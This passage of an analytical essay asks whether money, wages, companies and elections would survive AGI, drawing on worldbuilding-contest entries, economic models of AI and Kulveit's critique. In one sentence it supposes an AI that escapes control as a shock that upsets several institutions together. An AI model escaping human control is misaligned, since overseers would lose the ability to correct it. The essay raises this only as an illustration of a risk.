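In "To Light", the first-prize world by Mako Yass of New Zealand, a safe AI combines the wishes of all humanity. Yass told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that there shouldn't really be a difference between AI control and human control, since an AI that has people's interests at heart "hands the control right back". In the story, a convention agrees within a week on how to combine everyone's preferences. Yass has since admitted he didn't expect agreement to come so quickly, but he wrote it that way because he didn't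 want to predict endless conflict.

### What happened to money, companies and work

Wealth in "To Light" is almost perfectly equal, because every human receives the same share of humanity's future resources. Yass suggested in the podcast that if everyone also had the best possible financial advice, wealth might stay evenly spread without further redistribution, though he wasn't certain. Financial advice is only useful to people who can trade, and a critic of *AI 2040* expected trade in such shares to make inequality permanent.

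In Yass's world, drones shaped like doves hand out a free life-extending pill, but a later upgrade, which moves the mind into a tougher medium, takes years to become free, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023). Yass afterwards called this delay a "complete goof". The people who already had the upgrade would have had both the wealth and the desire to give it to everyone else. New medical technology usually starts out expensive, and the story had kept that pattern without anyone arguing for it.

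In Yass's entry, the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual reality by 2037, through glasses of ordinary size. People can then meet an outsider as easily as a colleague, and he thought it might become quite difficult to keep organisations separate. Companies have owners and contracts as well as walls to hold them together, but this is one of the few places where an entrant asked what a company needs in order to exist.

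In "AI for the People", anonymous hackers build a social network called Our Time, whose users can sell the records of what they do online. The payments amount to a basic income. Bornfree reasons that personal data would still be valuable when human labour isn't. Medical researchers might well pay for it. Advertisers are a less reliable source, because they pay to reach people who have money to spend, and if those people live mainly on data payments, advertisers would be funding the spending they hope to attract. Asked how the company behind Our Time would make a profit, Bornfree said "I'm not sure". The same world has a currency backed by carbon that people have kept out of the atmosphere, an idea Bornfree took partly from a Kim Stanley Robinson novel and partly from a real cryptocurrency in which Bornfree had invested.

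In "Peace Through Prophecy", nobody needs a job to live, but many people still do paid work. The world is rebuilding so fast that construction crews are scarce and travel the globe by private jet. Many other people earn money from hobbies, such as hosting parties or sailing competitively. The construction boom resembles the factory boom in *AI 2027*, and the shortage of workers explains the crews' pay. The shortage can last longer in "Peace Through Prophecy" because governments keep the most capable AI in secure laboratories and release the rest with strict limits.

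"Core Central" is vaguer. People increasingly don't need to work, and many take up study or hobbies. Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote it, called capitalism the least flawed system so far, because prices carry useful information, and hoped that the Cores could help countries do better. The HARMONIC AGI Team's entry keeps central governments everywhere but changes who owns companies. Worker-owned firms spread from a cooperative in India in 2028, and some countries pay their citizens to look after ecosystems.

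"Hall of Mirrors", a third-prize world that Michael Vassar devised with two collaborators, has the bleakest treatment of work. AI could in theory replace every office worker, yet most people keep their jobs. Vassar explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview that work in most organisations has become "pure office politics", followed by sessions with an AI therapist to recover from it. The dollar collapses in the 2030s. Most people owe more than they own and continue to receive credit as a matter of economic policy. If lenders don't expect repayment, this credit is really welfare that is still called a loan. Elected officials remain in office, but they influence their followers and hardly legislate. Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only American organisations that can still carry out large projects.

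This entry keeps more institutions in name only than any other discussed here. In its account, people now fight over a share of the wealth through jobs and loans, so nobody who receives a share wants to abolish them.

### How far the entrants believed in their worlds

Vassar found it "extremely contrived" that in his own story AGI arrives so early and people still handle it cautiously enough to survive. His best guess was that AGI would come much later. He put the chance that his social system would collapse well before 2045 at more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%, and regarded the story as close to a best case.

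Vassar had to put his world's only AGI, a DeepMind system called Siren, in strict quarantine to keep that world alive. When the host asked what effect Siren has on the world, Vassar said it has none, by design. The entry therefore meets the rule that AGI must exist, but it describes a society that weaker AI has damaged and AGI hasn't affected. Vassar still underestimated weaker AI, because Siren is the only system in his 2045 that could do important original mathematics, and real AI had already done that by 2026.

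Wagner saw the task as telling the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints. He doubted that humanity would be so lucky in the real world, and he warned readers not to take any of the entries as a sign that things would work out. Burden said he still didn't know how he felt about the imbalance of power between countries that adopt the Cores and neighbours that don't. Whitaker insisted that "Digital Nations" wasn't a utopia, and inequality in the scenario barely improves until AIs propose remedies.

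Yass entered because people were saying that nobody could meet the specification, and he saw holes in their argument. But much like the commenters on the launch post, he thought AGI would probably arrive abruptly and far exceed human abilities, with no long period of helpful robots first. His world is therefore the most thoroughly transformed of the winners.

### What the entries can show

Yass may not have been typical. Another commenter on the launch post said the rules had made them less interested, because the rules seemed inconsistent and would spread wrong assumptions. If many people felt that way and stayed out, the contest lost entrants who expected AGI to do away with present institutions. People who liked the premise had no such reason to stay out. The blogger dw2 (2022) called the ground rules "attractive" in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* and entered.

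The entrants also had much in common. Whitaker and Bornfree both came to the contest through the books of Max Tegmark, who heads the institute. Vassar used to lead an AI safety organisation, the Cambridge team studies AI and catastrophic risks, and The Millennium Project, a futurist organisation, entered a team that included its chief executive. Their deadline was in April 2022, more than seven months before the release of ChatGPT. Cryptocurrencies and virtual reality were in fashion then, and both appear repeatedly in the winning worlds. The entries resemble each other partly because they reflect what such people were reading that year.

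The contest's demand for hope skews the entries away from bad outcomes. An entrant who believed that people without wages would lose their political power had to invent a remedy or leave the problem out. The same people would have described more debt, oligarchs and rigged elections if the contest had asked for gloomy worlds.

The judges also seem to have favoured new political and social ideas. Before they announced the results, Wagner picked out six of the 20 finalists, including his own, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. All six were among the eight winning worlds that the podcast later featured. If the judges had chosen eight finalists at random, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 1,400, so either the six were plainly the best or Wagner and the judges had very similar tastes. The six differ greatly in style (Wagner compared "Core Central" to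 a UN report and "To Light" to wild science fiction), but nearly all of them have a striking new political or social idea. A dull world in which Congress, the dollar and the payslip carry on much as before might be more probable, but it would have had little chance of a prize.

For these reasons, the number of entries that keep an institution is very weak evidence of whether it will survive AGI. Individual entries are more useful because each can show that a combination of institutions is at least coherent, or show where it fails. Futarchy, for example, needs traders who disagree, regardless of who entered the contest or who won.

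### Later contests

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has also run a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045 that sought inspiring futures. *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the winning world, in which AI-powered prediction markets called Orare spread across Africa and then worldwide, strengthening liberal democracy and economic policy. Much the same idea had already helped one team win a prize in the Future of Life Institute's contest in 2022.

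*AI 2027*, published in 2025, invited readers to counter its forecast and said that thousands of dollars in prizes were planned for the best alternative scenarios. A reply to a forecast has to persuade people that it's more likely, but it needn't be cheerful. Someone who expects the European Union to dissolve or the dollar to become worthless can say so, which the rules of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest made difficult or impossible. These replies are probably biased in a different way, because anyone who rewrites *AI 2027* from the point where they think it goes wrong will inherit its companies, salaries and dollars up to that point, and may never question them.

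## General arguments for assuming that present institutions continue

A scenario writer could defend keeping money and wages without considering either one specifically, by using an argument that applies to every present institution. One historical argument is that these institutions survived steam, electricity and computers, so they will probably survive AGI as well. Another argument, about method, is that nobody can model a world in which everything changes, so a modeller has to hold something constant, and institutions are the obvious choice.

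### The argument from durability

Spelled out, the historical argument has three premises:

1. Money, wage labour, companies, nation-states and elections have survived several technological revolutions.
2. Whatever has survived several technological revolutions will probably survive the next one.
3. AGI is the next one, and it resembles the others in the ways that matter.

The history of the internet gives some support to the assumption that present institutions will continue, because people who expected states to keep their power over it were more accurate than people who expected the technology to end that power. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty on the internet. Governments now tax it, police it and in some countries switch it off.

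The institutions' ages support the argument less. Some of the dates below are debatable, especially for the nation-state, but no reasonable choice of dates would make the five ages similar.

| Institution | Early example | When it became common | What helped it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinage | Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, 7th century BC | Much of the Greek world by about 500 BC | Trade, taxes and soldiers' pay |
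| Mass wage labour | England, 18th century | More than half of the world's workers only in this century | Loss of access to land, then factories |
| Joint-stock company | Dutch East India Company, 1602 | After the mid-19th century, when new laws let founders register a company without a special charter | Long armed voyages, then railways |
| Nation-state | France after 1789 | After 1945, as the colonial empires broke up | Mass armies, taxation and schools |
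| Universal suffrage | New Zealand, 1893 | During the 20th century (Swiss women got the national vote in 1971) | Organised workers and wars that needed everyone |

Coinage is about twenty times as old as universal suffrage. If the technological revolutions that count are steam, electricity and computers, then coins and companies predate all three. Universal suffrage arrived at about the same time as electric light, so the computer revolution is the only one it has clearly survived. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from a short record, gives something that has survived *n* trials out of *n* a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of surviving the next. That is 4/5 for coinage and 2/3 for universal suffrage. A one-in-three chance of losing universal suffrage is too high to take elections for granted. Both estimates are generous because the formula counts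 AGI as one more trial of the same sort.

Mass wage labour fits the first premise badly, because it largely spread as a result of the industrial revolution rather than surviving it. Factories needed many people in one place at fixed hours. If that technology could make wage labour normal, another could presumably make it rare.

The list also includes only institutions that survived. Craft guilds controlled who could practise a trade in much of Europe for about six centuries. In 1750, the argument from durability would have favoured guilds over the joint-stock company, which was far newer and which Britain had restricted by law during the stock market bubble of 1720. But France abolished its guilds in 1791, and most of Europe followed. Politics probably contributed as much as machinery to their end, so the precedent is still relevant if AGI disrupts politics too.

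Even coinage has failed where the conditions that supported it disappeared. Rome had shipped coins to Britain largely to pay soldiers and officials. The shipments ended soon after 400, people in Britain stopped using coins within a few decades, and about two centuries passed before anyone there struck new ones. Coinage's long history didn't keep it in use after the army left, though its eventual return means the example doesn't show that money is fragile in the long run.

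Some institutions also appear continuous because their name has stayed the same while their powers have changed. The Dutch East India Company could wage war, build forts and sign treaties with foreign rulers, and a modern company with the same legal ancestry can do none of these. The claim that "the company survives AGI" may well be true if it allows for changes that large, but then a reader can learn very little from it about what companies would do.

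### Cotton pickers and telephone operators

Two American cases suggest when a technology changes an institution and when it leaves one alone.

After the Civil War, much of the South's cotton came from sharecroppers, families who farmed a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop. Sharecropping survived the spread of railways, telephones and electric light, but not the spread of cotton-picking machines. Machines picked about a tenth of the American crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, when sharecropping had almost disappeared. Historians disagree about how much of this the machines caused, since government farm payments and better jobs in northern cities were already pushing or drawing families off the land. But landowners had offered plots mainly to secure enough workers for the harvest, and the machines removed that need.

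Automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators but hardly affected wage labour as an institution. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that a decade after the switch, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Other employers still needed people, and the telephone company kept paying wages to the workers the exchange hadn't replaced.

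The number of jobs a technology eliminates is a poorer guide to whether it endangers an institution than whether it removes the condition that made the institution useful. The mechanical cotton picker removed the reason for sharecropping, whereas the automatic telephone exchange eliminated one job among thousands. The third premise of the durability argument looks weakest here, because steam, electricity and computers all left people necessary as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and AGI with capable robots might not. Mass wage labour, the nation-state and universal suffrage all spread under conditions that included a need for large numbers of people, so their history is the least informative about a world without that need. Coins and companies arose more from trade and pooled savings, so their history may be a better guide.

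The argument that institutions are durable works for the first years after AGI, before anyone has had time to replace the old laws and office-holders. It is a much better reason to assume that a parliament still exists in 2031 than in 2060.

### The argument from method

Economists have a different reason for assuming that institutions stay the same. They can only model how some things change by holding others fixed. They have decent equations for output and employment but nothing comparable for constitutions, which also usually change more slowly. A modeller who wants numerical results should therefore hold the constitution fixed.

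Each step in this argument is reasonable, but its conclusion is advice about modelling. A model with fixed institutions assumes that they continue, so its results are not evidence that they will. Similarly, someone can correctly calculate how long a bath takes to fill with the plug in without showing that the plug will stay in.

Two economic models from 2026 show this in practice. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic through its research institute, traces the American economy to 2030. It divides work into tasks and each task into instances, such as a single contract review, which either a worker or a machine performs. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear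 for people to do. Two further settings govern how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and does 40% of the work in those tasks, or 12% of all work. It cuts the cost of the work it does by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or a little over a third. Since labour initially receives 60% of national income, productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. Investment adds to this gain, making GDP 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year.

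To produce these numbers, Korinek and colleagues assume throughout that markets are competitive, the owners of capital collect its returns, and the government funds research with a tax on households. They acknowledge leaving out political economy, catastrophic risks and possible disruption in financial markets. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

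Most of these assumptions are easy to accept because the horizon is short. Few basic laws are likely to change in that time, and even the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, falls well short of AGI. Wages survive in that scenario because workers such as builders and electricians are still scarce. Average pay outside the cognitive occupations is 34% higher than it would have been without AI.

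But in the extreme scenario, the assumption is harder to defend even over four years. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would make up the cognitive workers' losses. They add that which institutions could share the gains is "beyond our framework". Unemployment on this scale would surely lead to some legislation before 2030. In March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks of the first lockdowns.

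Institutions can also affect a model through numbers that look purely economic. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. The average wage in their extreme scenario is then 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. If the stock grows by only 1%, the average wage is 9.2% lower, and if capital is available without limit at the going price, it is 30% higher. Governments partly determine which figure is right, because permits for power stations and rules on foreign investment affect how fast anyone can build. A change in planning law, which isn't in the model's equations, could therefore determine whether the average worker gains or loses.

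### Thirty years of current law

Dynan and colleagues look much further ahead, covering thirty years in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), so a short horizon can't justify their assumption that institutions stay fixed. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's long-term projections, which mostly assume that current federal tax and benefit law continues, and ask what AI would do to the national debt if Congress did nothing.

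In the mildest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.1% to 1.6%, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After three decades, GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the debt is 39 percentage points below the 175% of GDP it would have reached. About 30 of those points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices but not with wages, so faster growth leaves pensioners further behind workers.

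Dynan and colleagues assume that tax and spending rules stay fixed, but they doubt that Congress would keep them unchanged. Politicians have kept adjusting the rules, so federal revenue and a large part of spending have shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years. More than three quarters of the improvement in the debt comes from holding the rules fixed, so the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

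"Holding an institution fixed" can mean preserving its rules or preserving what those rules achieve, and over thirty years of growth the two produce different outcomes. If Congress leaves the Social Security Act unchanged, pensions shrink relative to wages and the programme serves its purpose less well. Congress would have to amend the Act for pensions to keep up with wages. Anyone who writes a scenario in which "the welfare state continues" has to choose between the same two meanings.

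Dynan and colleagues' assumption that institutions stay fixed for thirty years is defensible because the economy changes so little in their scenarios. Even in the most disruptive one, GDP is 35% higher after three decades than it would otherwise have been, and about 6% of workers have been displaced. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has almost as large a gain by 2030. The amount of economic change is therefore a better guide than calendar time to how long a modeller can safely hold institutions fixed. In *AI 2040*, American output grows by a little over 80% a year, or 35% in about six months. Neither paper's reasons for assuming fixed institutions would apply to an economy changing that fast.

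Dynan and colleagues hold the law fixed mainly as a baseline for judging alternatives, which take up most of their paper. These include public jobs, higher taxes on capital, a public investment fund and a basic income, which at $15,000 a person would cost more than $5 trillion a year. Dynan and colleagues point out that major economic transformations have often produced new fiscal institutions. During the Depression, the federal government employed millions of people directly, and it created Social Security partly to encourage older workers to give up their jobs to younger ones.

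### Kulveit's critique

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, thinks much of the economics of AGI goes wrong before any calculation starts. His 2026 essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* describes an economic model as a projection. It reduces a world with an enormous number of dimensions to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Solving the equations impresses people, but the difficult part is choosing what to include in the model.

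Economic models leave things out, much as the round shadow of a tin can doesn't show the can's height. The height can safely be ignored as long as it never changes. Kulveit argues that economics coped with earlier technologies, including ones that enthusiasts expected to transform society, for roughly this reason, since the things economists left out mostly stayed the same. He expects AGI to change them. The assumptions he lists as at risk include comparative advantage, secure property, the boundaries of firms, the idea that only humans consume, and preferences that more capable minds can't easily alter.

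Kulveit accepts two ways for economists to deal with this. One is to broaden the analysis. If a forecast depends on private property, the economist asks who would enforce property rights, then who would control the police and the army, then what weapons those forces would have, and assigns probabilities to the answers. This is hard and takes several disciplines, but Kulveit thinks forecasts and policy advice require it. The other way is to model one small part of the world and state clearly where the model does and doesn't apply.

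He objects to narrow work that readers take to be broad. He compares it to a "motte and bailey", a medieval castle with a strong tower (the motte) beside a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey). The tower is the paper's mathematics, which does follow from the assumptions. The courtyard is the summaries, posts and passing references, which circulate much more widely than the paper and omit the assumptions. When a critic attacks the broad claim, its defenders can retreat to the mathematics.

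This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the two 2026 models. Both sets of economists call their scenarios illustrations, refuse to attach probabilities, and list what they leave out. Kulveit himself has named Anton Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake. Korinek was invited to lecture at a workshop on post-AGI outcomes, and the introduction to the published transcript, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, praises the talk warmly. Still, the abstract of the Anthropic paper gives the 15% growth rate and the fall in labour's share without mentioning that politics is missing, and far more people will read the abstract than the caveats. The economists can't do much about careless readers, but they could have mentioned the omission in the abstract.

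Kulveit goes too far in suggesting that most such modelling is worse than admitting ignorance. A stated assumption is at least easier to find and change than a hunch. Korinek and colleagues, for example, have put their model online so that anyone can alter the settings.

### How much the assumptions cost

Kulveit supports his charge with the example of an analysis that rests on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, all ten hold, and the analysis is valid, in about 0.6% of possible worlds (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

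The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the ten assumptions to be independent, which is a strong condition. A single event, such as a coup or an AI that escapes control, could upset property, elections and markets together. Suppose the transition to AGI is equally likely to be orderly or disorderly, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of holding in an orderly transition and a 30% chance in a disorderly one. Each still has a 60% chance overall. But if the assumptions are independent within each type of transition, the chance that all ten hold is (0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰)/2, or about 17%, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure. If the assumptions either all hold or all fail, the chance is 60%.

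Kulveit also treats every failed assumption as invalidating the conclusion, although he defines a crucial consideration as one that *can* reverse a result. If a failed assumption invalidated the conclusion only a quarter of the time, the conclusion would survive each assumption with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, and would survive all ten in 35% of worlds.

| How the ten assumptions behave | Conclusion stands in |
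|---|---|
| Independent, and every failure is fatal | 0.6% of worlds |
| Independent, and half of failures are fatal | 11% |
| Orderly or disorderly transition, and every failure is fatal | 17% |
| Independent, and a quarter of failures are fatal | 35% |
| Orderly or disorderly transition, and a quarter of failures are fatal | 46% |
| All hold or fail together, and failure is fatal | 60% |

Dependence between assumptions can also make an analysis less likely to hold. Kulveit complains that some economists combine assumptions that are in tension, and if two assumptions can't both be true, the analysis is valid in no possible world. In the special case where the conclusion is a yes or no and each failed assumption reverses it, two failures cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, such a conclusion is right almost exactly half the time, which is much more than the 0.6% chance that all ten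 hold but no better than a coin toss.

Kulveit made up both the ten and the 60% as illustrations, so none of these percentages measures any real paper. The table does show that the answer depends far more on how the assumptions are connected, and on which failures matter, than on the number of assumptions. A critic therefore has to say which assumption fails and which conclusion fails with it. Kulveit did part of this in a discussion of his essay, where he put the chance that the central unstated assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which forecasts small effects, and one in a hundred for Philip Trammell's work on capital after AGI, which forecasts enormous ones.

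### What economists and other readers replied

One reader made a similar objection, asking for a model whose conclusion actually fails without such assumptions. Forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share don't obviously fail if some AIs become consumers or if AIs change what people want. The reader thought Trammell could just say he assumes that AI is well behaved and that markets and laws survive, instead of listing ten assumptions.

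Kulveit replied that calling an AI "well-behaved" leaves open whom it serves. He imagined a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests all its income, so the AI does exactly what its founder asked, but none of the income reaches any person. The example doesn't affect the growth forecast, but it undermines forecasts of who gets rich. This distinction seems right, because totals such as output can survive a good deal of institutional upheaval, whereas the distribution of income depends directly on ownership and law.

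An economist who works on growth and AI largely agreed with Kulveit and explained why papers keep assuming that present institutions continue. According to the economist, reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and journal editors prefer to play safe, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish than a new framework. This is only one person's experience, but it is plausible. If it is typical, the number of papers that keep present institutions partly reflects what journals accept, much as the winning worlds in the Future of Life Institute's contest partly reflected what the judges liked.

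In an earlier debate about AI, a defender of economic theory said that thousands of critics have complained about unproven assumptions, and that the complaint is far too general to count against economics in particular. That is a fair answer to the general complaint, but Kulveit's better point is more specific. He says which assumptions AGI would disturb and why earlier technologies didn't. Another reader defended the discipline by replying that Kulveit was attacking introductory macroeconomics, since economists such as Harold Demsetz long ago treated property rights as something to explain. Someone with a master's degree in economics doubted that the subject would matter in a world where AIs own property and can rewrite human preferences at will.

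### Economists who let institutions change

Some recent work questions what models usually hold fixed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object that most models either treat AI as a replacement for workers or pair it with human judgment that they take as given. They argue that growth is limited by people's capacity to check what AI has done. If they are right, auditors, inspectors and courts could matter more after AGI, at least while people can still do the checking.

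The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, goes through eight standard assumptions that AI may upset. Leigh argues that AI weakens the signals economists rely on as well as raising output. For example, employers could treat a university degree as evidence of learning because students who could write the essays had usually learned the material, and chatbots break that link. Many universities have responded by returning to supervised and oral examinations, so the institution has so far survived the loss of one of its conditions by going back to an older way of working. Examinations would not help, however, if employers lost interest in degrees because machines had come to do the jobs that graduates trained for, which may still happen.

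Dynan and colleagues report that Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect capital's share of income to approach 100% and governments to rely increasingly on taxing consumption. In that forecast, the tax code changes as a result of economic change instead of staying fixed.

The fullest treatment of changing institutions is a model that Acemoglu and James Robinson published in 2000 of why Western elites gave poorer people the vote. Acemoglu, whose 2024 paper Kulveit criticised, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. In the model, the rich hold power, but the poor can occasionally threaten a revolution. The rich could promise to share their wealth, but the poor have no reason to believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote solves this problem by giving the poor lasting control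 over taxes. Since this explanation depends on how dangerous the poor can be, an economist could rerun the model for a country in which machines do both the work and the fighting, and see whether the rich still have any reason to share power.

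## Money and prices

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both keep the dollar without explaining why. "Money will persist" combines three claims, which need separate support:

1. Goods will have prices, so that a certain amount of one thing trades for a certain amount of another.
2. People will hold and spend a medium of exchange, which they accept mainly because they expect to be able to pass it on.
3. That medium will be a currency that a state issues, such as the dollar.

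Prices can exist without a medium of exchange. About 3,200 years ago, the tomb-builders of Deir el-Medina in Egypt priced goods in weights of copper but usually paid in grain, cloth or oil. A medium of exchange can also exist without a state backing it. In camps during the Second World War, prisoners of war bought food and clothes from each other with cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted.

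If land will be scarce in 2060, that is a good reason to expect prices to exist then, but hardly any reason to expect them to be in dollars. Prices and dollars may also persist for some traders and not for others. AI systems might settle large deals in units of compute while people buy coffee with dollars, which would leave the dollar with a small part of its current function.

### From scarcity to prices

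The argument that prices will persist after AGI is that resources stay finite however good the technology is, and several parties want them and trade. The ratio at which they exchange one resource for another is a price. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), stresses the information in prices. Many separate actors can learn from prices what the others want, so Laine expects prices wherever many actors trade, even if the traders are AIs and people never see the prices. The one exception Laine makes is a world in which a single AI system does all the economic planning.

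Some people who say that money won't matter are talking about whether to save money for after AGI, not about whether the economy will still use it. One commenter on Laine's essay explained the claim this way, and Laine later conceded that opening with the phrase had probably been confusing.

Scarcity doesn't produce prices unless people can trade. Only about three dozen paintings by Vermeer survive, and most belong to museums that never sell them. One sold at auction in 2004 for about $30 million.

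In *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2012) argues that "intelligent matter", influence over public policy and land on Earth would stay valuable in a world of superhuman minds. He adds that usable energy, some chemical elements and historical artefacts, such as Vermeers, might stay scarce too. Hibbard was replying to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thought abundance would make money obsolete.

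Intelligent matter, which today would mostly mean compute, is the best item on the list. Hibbard argues that some people would always want to be more intelligent, so demand would exceed any finite supply. Influence over policy is the weakest item, because political rules determine what money can buy. A society could have many policy disputes and still give rich people no extra say in them.

### Elon Musk and the limits of abundance

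In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the podcast People by WTF that "money disappears as a concept". He called money a "database for labor allocation" and argued that nobody will need it once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). In July 2026 he told The Economist that money won't matter by 2036, because people only want it for goods and services and there will be more of both than anyone can consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

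Musk's description of money as a database covers only part of what money does. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* points out that the end of wages would change how people get money, but they could still need it to buy whatever remained scarce. Musk himself names some exceptions. In a podcast passage transcribed in Gigafact's *Energy is the true currency*, he says that nobody can pass a law and suddenly have a lot of energy. This is a large exception, since making or running almost anything takes energy. Storyboard18 reports that he also excludes unique works of art, as a case of artificial scarcity.

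Positional goods, whose supply cannot grow with output, are the clearest problem for the abundance argument. Royle asks who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared. Doubling everyone's income doesn't create another front row at a concert, so the same people get the seats at a higher price, unless the seats are allocated some other way.

Musk's favourite picture of a world without money is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In one of them, *Look to Windward* (2000), citizens who can have almost anything offer each other dinner invitations and sexual favours in return for concert tickets. The tickets have a price even though the citizens have no medium of exchange.

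Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, argues the opposite about land: it is plentiful, and only certain places are expensive, mostly cities and coasts. He says people who no longer commute have less reason to live in cities, and engineers can lengthen a coastline, as they have in Dubai. The argument about cities is plausible for suburbs whose main attraction is a short commute, but it doesn't explain much about places that people value for themselves. Saint-Tropez is expensive although few of its buyers go there for a job, and the villas on Dubai's artificial island are among the most expensive homes in the city. Pueyo allows that competition for status and relationships might still justify "some sort of currency".

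Pueyo also expects energy to become nearly free. It may become very cheap for households, but rapid growth would soon use up even an enormous supply. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would match all of that sunlight in 13 years, and waste heat would make the planet unbearably hot well before then. It would match the output of the Sun after 44 years. More efficient machines would delay these dates by only one year for each doubling of efficiency.

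People might never have enough compute. One reader of Laine's essay doubted that anyone could enjoy a whole planet much more than half of one, but another replied that twice the resources might support a life twice as long. A single person with unlimited wants would be enough to keep compute scarce. So would an AI with an ambitious goal, since it could always run more copies of itself.

Unlimited demand for compute would also mean that bread still has a cost, even if everyone has eaten enough, because the energy that bakes a loaf could run a computer instead. The cost may be too small to be worth charging for, as with a glass of tap water in a restaurant. Food might then be free for people, while the bakery's AI still pays the power station's AI for the energy it uses.

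A medium of exchange is less certain to survive than prices. It is useful because under barter, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. AI agents could instantly arrange swaps among hundreds of strangers, as hospitals already do on a small scale when they match kidney donors with patients. Money also reduces the number of ratios to track, since a thousand goods have 499,500 exchange ratios between them but only 999 prices if one good serves as money. That reduction matters much less when computers keep track of the ratios than when shopkeepers do.

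Some of Musk's critics reply that people also hold money because they don't know what they will need. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* argues that saving sets aside resources for an uncertain future, and that higher productivity doesn't remove the need for it. But people can also save by holding shares or land. If software could sell a tiny stake in a chip factory within a second to pay for a coffee, people would have little reason to keep a separate stock of money. A common unit for quoting prices would probably survive anyway, because it is convenient and takes almost no resources to maintain.

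### Could one planner do without prices?

Laine's exception is also the main argument against expecting prices at all. A superintelligence that controlled every mine, power station and factory could decide where everything goes without prices. In the socialist calculation debate, economists argued for decades about whether human planners could do this.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the socialist calculation debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagines a state that owns all the means of production and gives people coupons for consumer goods. People would still trade with each other. For example, a beer drinker and a teetotaller might swap drinks. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the state can't give some people three cigarettes in place of a cigar without cheating them. Mises therefore expected money to survive under socialism,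 but only for consumer goods.

Mises argued that machines, coal and land would have no prices in a socialist economy, because the state would own them all and nobody would trade them. The planners would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but they couldn't tell whether to generate electricity from a river or to extend a coal mine. Each project uses different materials over many years, and without prices there is no common unit for adding them up. Mises also argued that no single human mind could survey all the possibilities of production without prices, but this objection is much weaker if the planner is a superintelligence.

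The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with raising the problem of missing prices, but thought planners could find those prices by trial and error. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange 1936) describes a model in which a Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. Managers choose the cheapest way to produce and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats this until supply and demand match.

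By 1967 Lange considered even this procedure old-fashioned. He said a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, though he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. In the foreword to a later edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, five years of growth would cut that time to less than four months. Fedorenko's figure is not a measurement, but speed of calculation looks like the part of the problem AI is best placed to solve.

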